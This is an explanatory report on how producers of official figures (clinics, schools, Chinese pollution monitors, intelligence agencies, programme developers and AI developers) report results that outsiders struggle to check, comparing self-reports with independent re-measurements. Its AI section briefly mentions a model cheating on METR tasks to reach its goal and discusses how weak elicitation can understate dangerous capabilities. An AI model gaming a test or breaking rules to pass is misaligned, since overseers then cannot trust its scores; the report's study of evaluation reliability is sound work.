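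Clinic staff usually did not know about Gavi's payments, but other pressures pushed their figures up. To hide wasted doses, some may have reported vaccinations that never took place. Health centres also generally heard from their superiors only when a figure looked too low. This can inflate the total even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose half of all clinics overcount by 10 percent and half undercount by 10 percent. If managers correct only the low reports, the national total will be 5 percent too high.

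Clinics in Mozambique used to tick a sheet for each vaccination without noting the child's name or age. Some ticked the sheet when they collected the children's cards, before a nurse had checked whether each child needed the vaccine, and others filled it in from memory at the end of the month. After the country introduced more detailed records in 2008, reported coverage fell sharply towards the survey estimates, so poor record-keeping seems to have caused a good part of the gap there. Poor record-keeping doesn't readily explain why gaps grew after countries joined Gavi's scheme, unless the payments led managers to press harder for high numbers.

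The surveys have errors too. Critics argued that they understate coverage because mothers forget vaccinations. But in 16 earlier comparisons of mothers' answers with records, the answers were too low in five, too high in seven and about right in four. Surveys may even overstate coverage, because they miss orphans and children who live only with their fathers, and health services often miss these children too. The largest doubt arises because some surveys contradict each other. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two for Pakistan in 2012 that put coverage at 65 and 81 percent. A single survey would be weak evidence against a government's figure, but Lim and colleagues used nearly 600, and 39 of the 51 countries had reported more additional children than the surveys implied.

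A gap between the official and survey figures for one country may still mean little. Sudan reported about 266,000 additional children, more than the surveys implied. But the interval around the survey estimate ran from about −204,000 to 454,000, so the official number could well have been right.

Over-reporting does not mean that the scheme failed. Gavi cites an independent assessment from 2006 that found the payments had helped raise coverage, especially in countries where it had been lowest. According to the surveys, the participating countries vaccinated 7.4 million more children.

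### School enrolment

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official enrolment figures for African schools with 46 household surveys in 21 countries and found a similar pattern. The average increase in enrolment was 3.1 percentage points larger in the official figures, about a third more than in the surveys. Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting* reports that official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries. The researchers found no such bias outside Africa.

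"The Political Economy of Bad Data" traces much of the gap between official enrolment figures and household surveys to a change in school funding. Many African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil instead. A school gained nothing by adding a false name to its register while parents paid, but under the grants each extra name could bring in money. Official enrolment was only 2.4 percentage points higher than in the surveys before countries abolished fees, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

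The researchers estimated this growth using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the gap in countries that abolished fees with the change over the same period in countries that did not. If registers everywhere were getting worse at the same rate, the method would subtract that trend.

The method cannot rule out an innocent explanation. Free schooling attracts new pupils, some of whom may enrol in January and stop coming by June. The register would then correctly show who had enrolled, while parents interviewed later in the year might say their child was not at school. Someone could test this by visiting schools on a random day, comparing the pupils present with the register, and asking the family of each absent pupil when the child left. Dropping out could not explain any names that belonged to no real child.

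Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misreported vaccination figures to donors, but were themselves misled about schools by the people running local services. Appealing to a ministry's honesty may therefore not fix the problem, because a ministry of education may pass on its figures in good faith. It may even lose money because of them, since it pays the grants. The ministry both judges the schools and produces the national figure. The field studies of vaccination suggest that the two cases are less distinct, because over-reporting of vaccinations also began in clinics whose staff had never heard of the donor's payments.

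### Air pollution

China's switch to automatic air monitors gave a clearer comparison, because the producer of the figures changed on a particular day while the air stayed much the same. Before the switch, local officials had considerable control over the readings. Between 2013 and 2015, the government built a national network of about 1,500 automatic stations in 367 cities, according to discussion slides in *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research.

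In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used a regression discontinuity design. They made 654 comparisons of reported PM10, or fine dust, just before and just after cities switched to new monitors. Pollution varies with the weather and the season, but turning on a new monitor should not make it jump. Because cities switched on different days, bad weather might coincide with the switch in one city but is very unlikely to do so across hundreds of comparisons.

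Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher, so the old readings had been about 26 percent lower than the new ones (1 − 1/1.35). Unusual clusters of readings just below the official limit had already suggested that some cities altered their data, but did not show by how much.

The 35 percent jump may not all be due to deception. Honest readings can change when equipment is replaced or a monitor is moved. In the 2020 version of the study, under-reporting was greater in more polluted cities and in those with lower incomes. Officials in the dirtiest cities had the most to hide, but poor instruments might also make their largest errors in dirty air. The link with income is harder to explain by instrument error, unless poorer cities had bought worse instruments or maintained them badly. Deliberate under-reporting seems likely to account for much of the jump, though the comparison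 cannot separate it from the effect of better equipment.

The false readings also affected what people did. After a city automated its monitors, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters. The air had not suddenly worsened, so residents had probably been buying too little protection because they believed the earlier figures.

An automatic monitor may not stay independent either. The ABFER slides discuss a more recent study of pollution control in China that links a reform to new collusive ties and then to more under-reporting. Whoever judges the body and sets up a second source therefore has to keep checking who controls that source.

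### A secret programme's successes

For years the US National Security Agency collected the records of nearly all calls handled by some American telephone companies. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor. In response, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which either this programme or another aimed at foreigners abroad had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 of the 54 involved the telephone records.

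The case files were secret, so outsiders could not check the list, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, could. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the Board chairman's testimony to Congress, describes classified briefings, access to secret documents and court opinions, and a demonstration of the programme at the NSA. The Board let the agencies correct factual errors in its draft, but nobody outside the Board reviewed the substance of its analysis.

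The Board went through the 12 cases and asked what the records had contributed to each. Some cases appear in more than one row.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
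| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Helped directly to discover a plot | 0 |
| Helped directly to disrupt a plot | 0 |

These cases were real. In 2009, for example, Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway, and the NSA searched its telephone records during the investigation. But the agencies had discovered the plot by intercepting his emails to an al-Qaeda courier. The search's only concrete result was the number of an accomplice whom the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) already knew about.

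The one suspect the records helped to identify was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man later convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He had not planned an attack. The FBI had investigated him years before, and his phone number was already linked to ongoing investigations, so the Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

The dispute was therefore about the programme's effect. The agencies counted cases in which they had used the records, as English councils had counted families who met the criteria. The Board asked what would have happened otherwise, and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Because the Board relied on the agencies' files and their choice of cases, it could not have found a success that they had left out. That is a small weakness, since the agencies had good reason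 to put forward their best examples. In December 2013, a separate review group appointed by the president had also concluded that the information was not essential to preventing attacks.

Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with its assessment of the programme's value. Brand argued that the records were useful mainly because analysts could search them at once in a future emergency, so past results were a poor test. She also thought the records could have helped prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the hijackers had telephoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. The majority replied that the NSA knew the Yemeni number and could have asked the telephone companies for calls to it, without collecting everybody's records.

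Brand's general point is reasonable, because a fire alarm is worth having even in a year without fires. But it differs from the claim in the list of successes. Seven years without a clear success do not rule out that the programme could have helped, but they make it less likely that it would have helped often.

### AI developers' benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a much smaller gap than in these cases when it tested AI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It compared its own results with published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, among models released between 2023 and 2025.

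The table gives seven of the eight. It leaves out Mistral's model because its score was not self-reported. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for it, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Scores are percentages, and the gap is the developer's score minus Epoch's.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
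| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each gap by its standard error to get a z-score, and called a gap significant if the z-score was beyond about 1.96 in either direction. The largest z-score was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick, so no model's score differed significantly from Epoch's. There were complaints about how Meta presented Llama 4's results elsewhere, but on GPQA the gap was within the range that chance could explain.

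But each of these tests could detect only a large discrepancy. A gap has to reach 3.9 points to be significant when the standard error is 2 points, and 6.3 points when it is 3.2. A developer that had added 3 points to its score would usually have passed.

Combining the seven models gives a more sensitive test. Six of the seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch, and the average gap is 8.0/7 = 1.14 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by seven, or √51.2/7 = 1.02 points. The pooled z-score is then about 1.1, and chance alone would produce an average gap at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so the scores are consistent with no exaggeration or with an average exaggeration of a point or two, but probably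 not with one of 5 points.

Counting only the direction of the gaps gives a similar answer. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six of the seven would be positive one time in 16, which is mildly suspicious but far from proof. Including Mistral, whose published score was 2.7 points below Epoch's, would have cut the average gap to 0.7 points and made the developers look better than their own reports justify.

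The calculation is rough for two reasons. It ignores the random error in the developers' own runs, which makes the gaps look more significant than they are. It also includes any part of Epoch's standard error that comes from the choice of questions, which has the opposite effect. That part should cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, because both sides used the same questions. Results for each question from both sides would settle the matter, because a tester could then look only at the questions on which the two runs disagreed.

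Even a perfect match would not prove that the scores measure scientific ability, because a model that had seen the questions during training would score too high on both the developer's test and Epoch's. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. It is still good evidence that these developers did not grossly inflate these scores, for instance by letting a model answer each question many times and submitting its most common answer. Epoch looked for this and found no sign of it.

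### When a low score is convenient

Developers also test whether their models could do harm, for example by helping someone break into computer systems. An error that lowers the score on a hacking test is convenient for the developer, because a high score may oblige it to delay the model's release or add costly safeguards, whereas a high score on a science test helps to sell the model.

A developer can get a low score without altering any results, because the score depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show what it can do. The tester chooses the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task each time it tries. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40 percent for ten attempts and 92 percent for fifty. All three figures are correct, and which is most relevant depends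 on whether a real attacker could keep trying and could tell when an attempt had worked.

This makes gaps between testers harder to interpret than in the other cases. If an outsider scores 40 percent where the developer scored 5, the developer may have given the model too little help, or the outsider may have given it help that no attacker would have. To tell these apart, a reader needs both testers' prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. But if the outsider's successes are genuine, the model can do the task even though the developer's attempts failed, so a score on a danger test is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do.

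For the same reason, two low scores that agree are less reassuring than two high ones. Both testers may have used the same weak set-up. Epoch's comparison is little help here, because it covers a test on which every developer had good reason to get the best performance out of its model.

Whether a scoring rule is strict or lenient can also depend on what is being tested. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its standard rule counted cheating as failure and gave the lowest of its three estimates. That rule is strict for judging whether a product is useful, but it may be lenient for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a model that breaks the rules to reach its goal has shown an ability that matters to safety.

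### Why some gaps are larger than others

Some of the largest gaps occur where bodies are paid for each unit they report. The best evidence comes from the African schools, where the gap grew within the same countries after funding became tied to pupil numbers. Because the vaccination scheme paid for growth, modest errors in coverage were expensive. But large gaps also occur without payment. Official vaccination coverage was already well above survey estimates before Gavi paid anyone, and Chinese cities under-reported pollution when they stood to gain mainly awards and good ratings.

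How easily someone else can check a figure seems to matter at least as much. AI developers have a strong commercial interest in high benchmark scores, yet the scores Epoch checked were close to those it measured itself. Outsiders could run those models, so a developer that exaggerated a score could have lost its credibility within weeks. A resident of a Chinese city could not have set up an official monitor, and few donors could send interviewers to thousands of villages every year. Epoch's result is therefore weak evidence about scores for models that a developer has kept to itself. Benchmark scores may also be easier to get right than a national count of children, because a computer marks the answers and nobody has to estimate how many infants there are.

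In most of these comparisons, the error favored the producer. Health services and schools overstated the number of children, while cities understated the amount of dust. Someone who knows only what a producer stands to gain can therefore often guess which way its figure is wrong, but not by how much.

These comparisons cannot show how common large gaps are, because researchers tend to re-measure figures they already suspect, and journals may be more interested in a scandal than in a match. The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare. A 35 percent rise in reported dust, a 10-point increase in an enrolment gap and a doubling of additional vaccinations are measured on different scales, and the vaccination gap shrinks to a few points when expressed as coverage. Re-measuring every figure in a random sample of official figures would give a fairer estimate.

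## Do developers who evaluate their own programmes find larger effects?

A "developer" is whoever designed a social, educational or medical programme, such as a course for young offenders, a reading scheme or a new drug. Developers often evaluate their own programmes or pay for the evaluation. On average, they report larger effects than outsiders do. Researchers disagree about whether developers' interests bias the results or programmes work better when their designers help run them.

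Comparisons of developers with outside evaluators cover hundreds of evaluations, so they are a better guide to what usually happens than the re-measurements of vaccinations and air pollution, which were often done because someone already suspected the official figure. But in those re-measurements, two sources measured the same thing. Developers and outsiders mostly ran separate trials in different places, which makes the gap between their results harder to explain.

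### The size of the gap

Most of these evaluations compare people in a programme with a control group outside it. To combine results from different tests, researchers convert each into an effect size, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If a reading scheme raises the average by 3 points and pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15, the effect size is 0.2.

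Petrosino and Soydan (2005) studied programmes meant to stop offenders from reoffending. They reviewed 50 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and found 12 that had tested whether the evaluator's influence over the treatment mattered. In 11 of the 12, effects were larger when the evaluator was influential or involved. Petrosino and Soydan then pooled 300 randomised trials, and the most influential evaluators again reported substantially larger effects. Olds (2009), in *In Support of Disciplined Passion*, summarises their result as large effects when developers tested a programme and no effects when independent evaluators did. Olds is a developer himself. His team created the Nurse–Family Partnership, in which nurses visit low-income mothers, and ran its trials.

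Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, also found larger effects in evaluations that developers conducted or paid for than in independent ones. They used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research. An earlier draft covered more than 150 studies, according to the education magazine Kappan. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* put the developers' advantage at 70 percent, so if independent evaluations found an average effect of 0.10, developers' evaluations would have found 0.17.

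The main synthesis for drugs and medical devices is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27 percent more likely than others to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 37 percent). If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would be. This ratio measures how often results were favourable, not how large the effects were. Nineteen papers had data on effect sizes, but in forms too different to combine. Healio's *Despite increased scrutiny, bias remains ‘concerning’ component of cancer research* (2013) describes a similar result from 1,534 cancer studies published in 2006, where randomised trials with declared conflicts of interest were more likely to have positive findings.

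### The two explanations

The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2009) set two explanations against each other and concluded that nobody could yet reject the less flattering one, the "cynical" view. It rests on three premises:

- A developer gains from a good result, whether in money, in reputation or in seeing a cherished idea confirmed.
- An evaluator has to decide whom to include, which test to use, how to analyse the data and whether to publish, and several answers are usually defensible.
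- People with an interest in the result tend to choose the answers that favour it, often without noticing.

If all three are true, developers will overestimate the effect even if they deliver the programme no better than anyone else. This can happen without fraud. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud, but that developers mostly believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best.

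The "high-fidelity" view also has three premises:

- The programme works when staff deliver it as designed.
- It works less well when they do not.
- Developers, who know which parts matter and often train the staff, keep closer to the design.

On this view, the larger effect is real, but only people whom the developer serves will get it. The developer's result can still mislead a school that buys a reading scheme and runs it alone, because that school should expect the smaller effect.

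The two views lead to different predictions.

| | Cynical view | High-fidelity view |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of delivery | Developers need not deliver better | Developers deliver better, and better delivery produces larger effects |
| Outcome measures | The gap is large on tests close to the programme's content and small on tests that others wrote | The gap also appears on tests that others wrote |
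| Unpublished studies | Developers hold back more failed trials, so including them narrows the gap | Including unpublished trials makes little difference |
| Outsiders deliver equally well | They still find smaller effects | They find the same effects |

The high-fidelity view also allows for a wider gap on the developer's own test, because good teaching improves pupils' scores most on exactly what the teacher taught. The two views differ on how much of the gap should remain when everyone uses an outside test.

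### Evidence on delivery

Olds cites a review of over 500 studies of prevention programmes, which concluded that well-delivered programmes had two to three times the effect of poorly delivered ones. Differences that large could easily account for the 70 percent gap in education, but they fit the offender programmes less well. If poor delivery cut an effect by half or two-thirds, independent evaluators should still have found a third to a half of it, but on Olds's summary they found no effect. The high-fidelity view could explain that only if delivery was so poor that the programmes stopped working. The review may also overstate the effect of delivery, because organisations that deliver a programme well may have steadier staff or easier clients, which could improve the results too.

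Eisner had compared developers' and outsiders' results for four programmes, and Olds re-examined the trials of three. For one of these, Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, the evidence on delivery counts against the high-fidelity view. Independent evaluators found that the programme increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm was greater when staff followed the design more closely. The developers' original study had not assigned pupils at random, and pupils refused the programme much more often than they refused to join the control group. Those who accepted may have been readier to change, which would make the programme look effective even if nobody slanted the analysis.

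Project ALERT, a school programme against drug use, fits the high-fidelity view better. In the developers' trials, teachers delivered it and fewer pupils started using cigarettes or marijuana. In the independent trial, adults and teenagers hired through a state extension service delivered it, and it had no effect. The independent evaluators later found that it had worked in groups whose adult leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. These evaluators had no stake in the programme's success, but an analysis of subgroups after a disappointing overall result is more likely to produce a chance finding.

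The third programme, Triple P, teaches parenting skills. Olds read ten randomised trials whose research teams included the developer and found the results remarkably positive. But he could not tell from the reports who had assigned families to groups, at what stage, or whether the analyses included every family assigned. If researchers drop the families who gave up on the course, the remaining families may look better for reasons unrelated to the course. Because the reports omit these details, readers cannot tell whether the work was careful or biased.

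### Outcome measures and missing trials

Suppose a scheme teaches 50 words, and its pupils can then read 10 more of them than other pupils can. The developer's test uses 20 of the 50 words, so the pupils get 4 more right. An outside test draws 20 words from a list of 1,000 that includes the 50. It contains one taught word on average, so the pupils get 0.2 more right. If scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 5, the effect sizes are 0.8 and 0.04. The same learning produced both, but a parent who wants to know whether a child reads better should look at the second.

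Education researchers have repeatedly found larger effects on tests they designed themselves than on independent tests. The difference remains in meta-analyses that adjust for study quality and delivery quality, which supports the cynical view's prediction. But academics without a product also write their own tests, so developers' interests don't fully explain the difference.

Effect sizes can also differ between studies that find the same learning gain. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, covers 197 studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries. One extra word read per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the study. If developers tend to test pupils of similar ability, whose scores vary less, they will report larger effects for the same gain.

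Unpublished trials are harder to count. Wolf suspected that a company with a failed trial would call it a pilot and file it away, which would be selective disclosure. A rough calculation shows how much of this the 70 percent gap would require. Suppose every trial has a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.10, and developers withhold all results below some cut-off. If the cut-off is a standard errors above the true effect, the published average is

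0.10 + 0.10 × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

Developers would have to withhold about 44 percent of their trials to raise this to 0.17. If the trials were four times as large, the standard error would be 0.05 and developers would have to withhold about 80 percent. Withheld trials could therefore explain much of the gap among small trials, but probably not among large ones.

Effects tend to be smaller in larger studies. Tobler and colleagues found that the average effect of interactive drug-prevention programmes in schools fell from 0.35 to 0.08 as the number of students increased. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but Tobler's team attributed it to poorer delivery at larger scale, which fits the data equally well.

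Drug trials are a useful comparison because their results depend less on how well the treatment is delivered. A pill contains the same dose whoever pays for the trial, yet sponsored studies had better results. Lundh and colleagues found sponsored studies no worse than others on random assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and better at concealing who had received which treatment, so the standard checks on a trial's quality did not explain the gap. A company may have compared its drug with a weak alternative or left bad trials unpublished. It may also have dropped its least promising drugs before paying for a large trial, in which case the drugs it tested really were better.

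### When outsiders do the measuring

In 2012 criminologists pooled 42 evaluations of police strategies, such as concentrating patrols where most crimes happen. Evaluators who had helped design a strategy or solve problems in delivering it did not report larger effects. The researchers concluded that the cynical view had no support in policing. But the high-fidelity view also predicts larger effects when the evaluator is involved, so the result counts against both. It is also weak evidence about people who sell a programme, because a researcher can be closely involved in delivery without earning anything when another police force copies the strategy. The Society for the Study of Addiction's *Conflict of interest in prevention research* (2019) distinguishes conflicts of interest from involvement in delivery.

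Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, answered Eisner with a case in which the developers' own analyses found a smaller benefit than independent ones. They had designed or directed 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders typically meet their victims to discuss the harm done. They analysed the four trials in Canberra themselves, while independent researchers analysed seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis. The average effect on reconvictions over two years was 0.00 in the Canberra trials (95 percent interval −0.16 to 0.16) and −0.19 in the other eight (−0.29 to −0.09), where a negative number means fewer reconvictions. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.10, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20.

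The British trials matter most for the dispute because Sherman and Strang ran the programme there, while Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University led the evaluation. Across the seven trials, offenders assigned to conferences had 27 percent fewer reconvictions. An outside evaluator thus found a benefit when the developers delivered the programme, as the high-fidelity view predicts.

Even so, the developer had some influence on the measurement. The government asked Sherman and Strang to comment on Shapland's draft, and Sherman argued that counting how many people reoffended, rather than how often, was biased against the programme. Shapland added an analysis of how often they reoffended, which produced the statistically significant result, although none of the seven trials was significant alone. The frequency of offending is a sensible measure, but the developer proposed it after seeing the draft.

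The places differed too. In Canberra, police leaders kept changing and delivery suffered. Aboriginal offenders there also reacted badly to the conferences, and arrests rose by more than 300 percent among those assigned to them.

Canberra may not count as a developer's evaluation. Sherman and Strang considered themselves independent evaluators at the time, although they trained the police and pressed them to refer cases. They point out that published reports almost never contain such details. Anyone sorting hundreds of trials by evaluator will therefore misclassify some, and if those errors are random, they make the gap look smaller than it is.

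### Other differences between the trials

Developers usually run the first trial of a programme, and others tend to repeat it only if the result looks good. Some first results look good partly by luck, so later results will be smaller on average even if nobody is biased and delivery stays the same. Ioannidis (2005) followed up 45 highly cited clinical studies that had reported that a treatment worked. Later studies contradicted seven and found weaker effects for another seven, while 20 were replicated and 11 remained largely untested. To separate this pattern from a developer effect, researchers would need to compare developers' second and third trials with outsiders' trials at the same stage.

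Developers may also choose promising places. Sherman and Strang suggest that developers are drawn to partners who seem likely to deliver a programme competently. The economist Hunt Allcott examined 111 trials of an energy-saving programme that one company ran with local utilities in the United States. The earliest trials tended to be in places where the programme had a large impact, and the effects declined at later sites. A report from the US National Academies advises expecting smaller effects when a programme expands, even if staff deliver it faithfully.

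Some of the gap could come from independent evaluations that understate a programme's effect. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) argue that changes in delivery and errors in evaluation can make an effective programme appear to fail. Sherman and Strang suspect that some independent evaluators want to prove a programme useless, or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Their example is an experiment in Kansas City, whose evaluators reported that police patrols made no difference to crime. Robbery had changed substantially, but with only 15 patrol beats the change was not statistically significant. A later trial at 110 crime hot spots concluded that patrols did make a difference.

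### Separating the two explanations

Let θ be a programme's effect when outsiders deliver it, f the extra effect when the developer delivers it, and b the bias when the developer measures it.

| Who delivers | Who measures | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | θ |
| Developer | Developer | θ + f + b |
| Developer | Outsiders | θ + f |

Most existing comparisons use only the top two rows, and the difference between them is f + b. As with a single reported figure, more data of the same kind cannot show how much of that difference is real and how much is bias, but the bottom row can. If the developer finds an effect of 0.30 and outsiders who deliver the programme themselves find 0.10, a result of 0.28 in the bottom row would mean that most of the gap was real, while 0.12 would mean that most of it was bias.

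This works only if the sites are comparable, so researchers should choose at random which ones the developer runs. They would also need about 780 people in each group of each trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two trials' results. It would be cheaper to estimate the bias by having the developer and the outsiders measure the same people in the same trial. Delivery would be identical, and much of the random error would cancel out. Both would have to commit to their methods beforehand without seeing each other's results.

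The Education Endowment Foundation's *Do EEF trials meet the new ‘gold standard’?* describes how the foundation pays for trials in English schools and appoints an independent evaluator for every one. By contrast, 12 of the 27 curriculum trials in a review by Ginsburg and Smith had authors with links to the developer. Independent evaluation removes the most direct way for a developer's bias to affect the result, but it does not show how large that bias would have been unless the developer also measures the result.

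### What carries over to sole-source figures

A training agency can leave out difficult cases, choose a flattering measure or drop a bad year, just as a developer can. Outsiders are less likely to notice, because the agency may publish no methods. Olds could identify what was missing from the Triple P reports because trials have a standard set of details to report, but readers have much less to question when they see only a success rate.

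The 70 percent gap is a difference in effects, and most sole-source figures are outcomes, so a judge should not assume that every such figure is 70 percent too high and cut it accordingly. If an agency overcounts jobs among its own trainees, the error is much larger relative to the programme's effect than to the trainees' job rate. Similarly, a small overstatement of vaccination coverage can greatly inflate the reported increase in children vaccinated.

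A control group can also protect against error, because an overcount of the same size in both groups cancels out when they are compared, just as a steady bias cancels out in a trend. Sole-source figures often have no control group, so they lack this protection.

Knowing that the producer has an interest doesn't tell readers how much to adjust its findings. *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests* (Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues, 2015) examined 136 articles that developers had co-written about programmes for children and families, and found that disclosure was poor. Better disclosure might not help much. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the researcher Sah reported that people often ignore disclosure statements or discount the findings inconsistently.

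The high-fidelity explanation matters less when an outsider re-measures a sole-source figure directly. Both figures then describe the same programme, so better delivery cannot explain why the producer's is higher. If the outsider instead tests a copy run by other staff, better delivery could explain the gap, and a lower result may be correct for the copy without showing that the producer's figure was wrong.

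## AI developers as the only source of results about their own models

To re-measure a figure, an outsider needs access to whatever the producer measured. Anyone can repeat some of the tests that an AI developer reports for its own model, but other results describe events inside the company that nobody else saw. Decisions about whether a model is safe to use increasingly depend on results that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

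### Who could repeat a result

| Result | Who could repeat it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public test of a released model | Anyone who can pay to run it | Score on published science questions |
| Test with private questions | Whoever holds the questions | Score on a company's own research tasks |
| Test of an unreleased model | Outsiders the developer invites | Hacking score before launch |
| Training runs, internal incidents and staff use | Only the developer | Share of the company's code that AI wrote |

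The GPQA scores that Epoch AI compared with its own belong in the first row. Competitors can check such scores too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes Anthropic's own test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The OpenAI model scored 57.5 percent with one set of supporting software and 64.7 percent with OpenAI's own. Anthropic used the higher score in its comparison table.

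Some tests keep their questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Only the owner of the questions can then repeat the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, tested Opus 4.6 on its own private set of puzzles. That score is not sole-source, because the foundation is not responsible for the model. But Anthropic is the only source of scores from Anthropic's in-house tests of research skill, because outsiders can use Opus 4.6 but don't have the tasks.

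Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic is the only source of scores for that model until it lets someone else run it.

Even after a model is released, outsiders cannot reproduce all of its scores. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in its training, including some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. For many of its tests for dangerous capabilities, it reported the highest score from any version. This is a cautious choice, but the public cannot use those versions, so an outsider might get a lower score only because the model they tested refuses more requests.

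Nobody can measure the results in the last row again, because an incident inside a company happens only once. The company keeps the logs, and if it agrees, an outsider can read them or question the staff, but that is an audit of the producer's records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did some work of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from developers' internal use of AI.

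### Why safety decisions rest on internal results

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches one of these thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company built a series of research tasks to show that its models had not reached that threshold.

A low score on tasks that an expert could finish in a day shows that a model cannot replace a researcher. A high score does not show that it can, because the model may still be unable to plan a week's work or notice that a result makes no sense.

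By February 2026, most of the scores were high. The table gives six of them.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level AI code | 190 times faster | 100 times | Yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times | Yes |
| Improving a weaker model's performance on a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Research tasks based on Anthropic's own work | 0.612 | 0.6 | Yes |
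| Forecasting, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | No |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 65.8% | 90% | No |

Anthropic ran each test 30 times and for most of them reported the best attempt, which is the cautious choice on a danger test.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the automated tests, so they no longer provided useful evidence against the threshold, and said it would probably discontinue them. It based its decision about the threshold mainly on a survey of its own staff. It also reviewed employees' use of the model and found many real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Both kinds of evidence belong in the last row of the first table.

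In biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 on a multiple-choice virology test, against 0.221 for experts, and was the first Anthropic model to pass the thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. The assessment therefore relied more on expert judgement and on trials with people. In one trial, scientists with access to the model wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus and averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

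The producer also decides what such a result means. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes a warning less likely. Opus 4.6 would have passed under either threshold, and Anthropic disclosed the change. But participants in the Opus 4.6 trial had three days, whereas those in the previous trial, who used the older Opus 4.5, had four and averaged 5.6 errors. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the newer model was less helpful or its users had less time.

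Anthropic's staff also judge the results. Several teams test the model and write a report, and another internal team criticises the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards to apply. Customers, regulators and the public see the figures afterwards.

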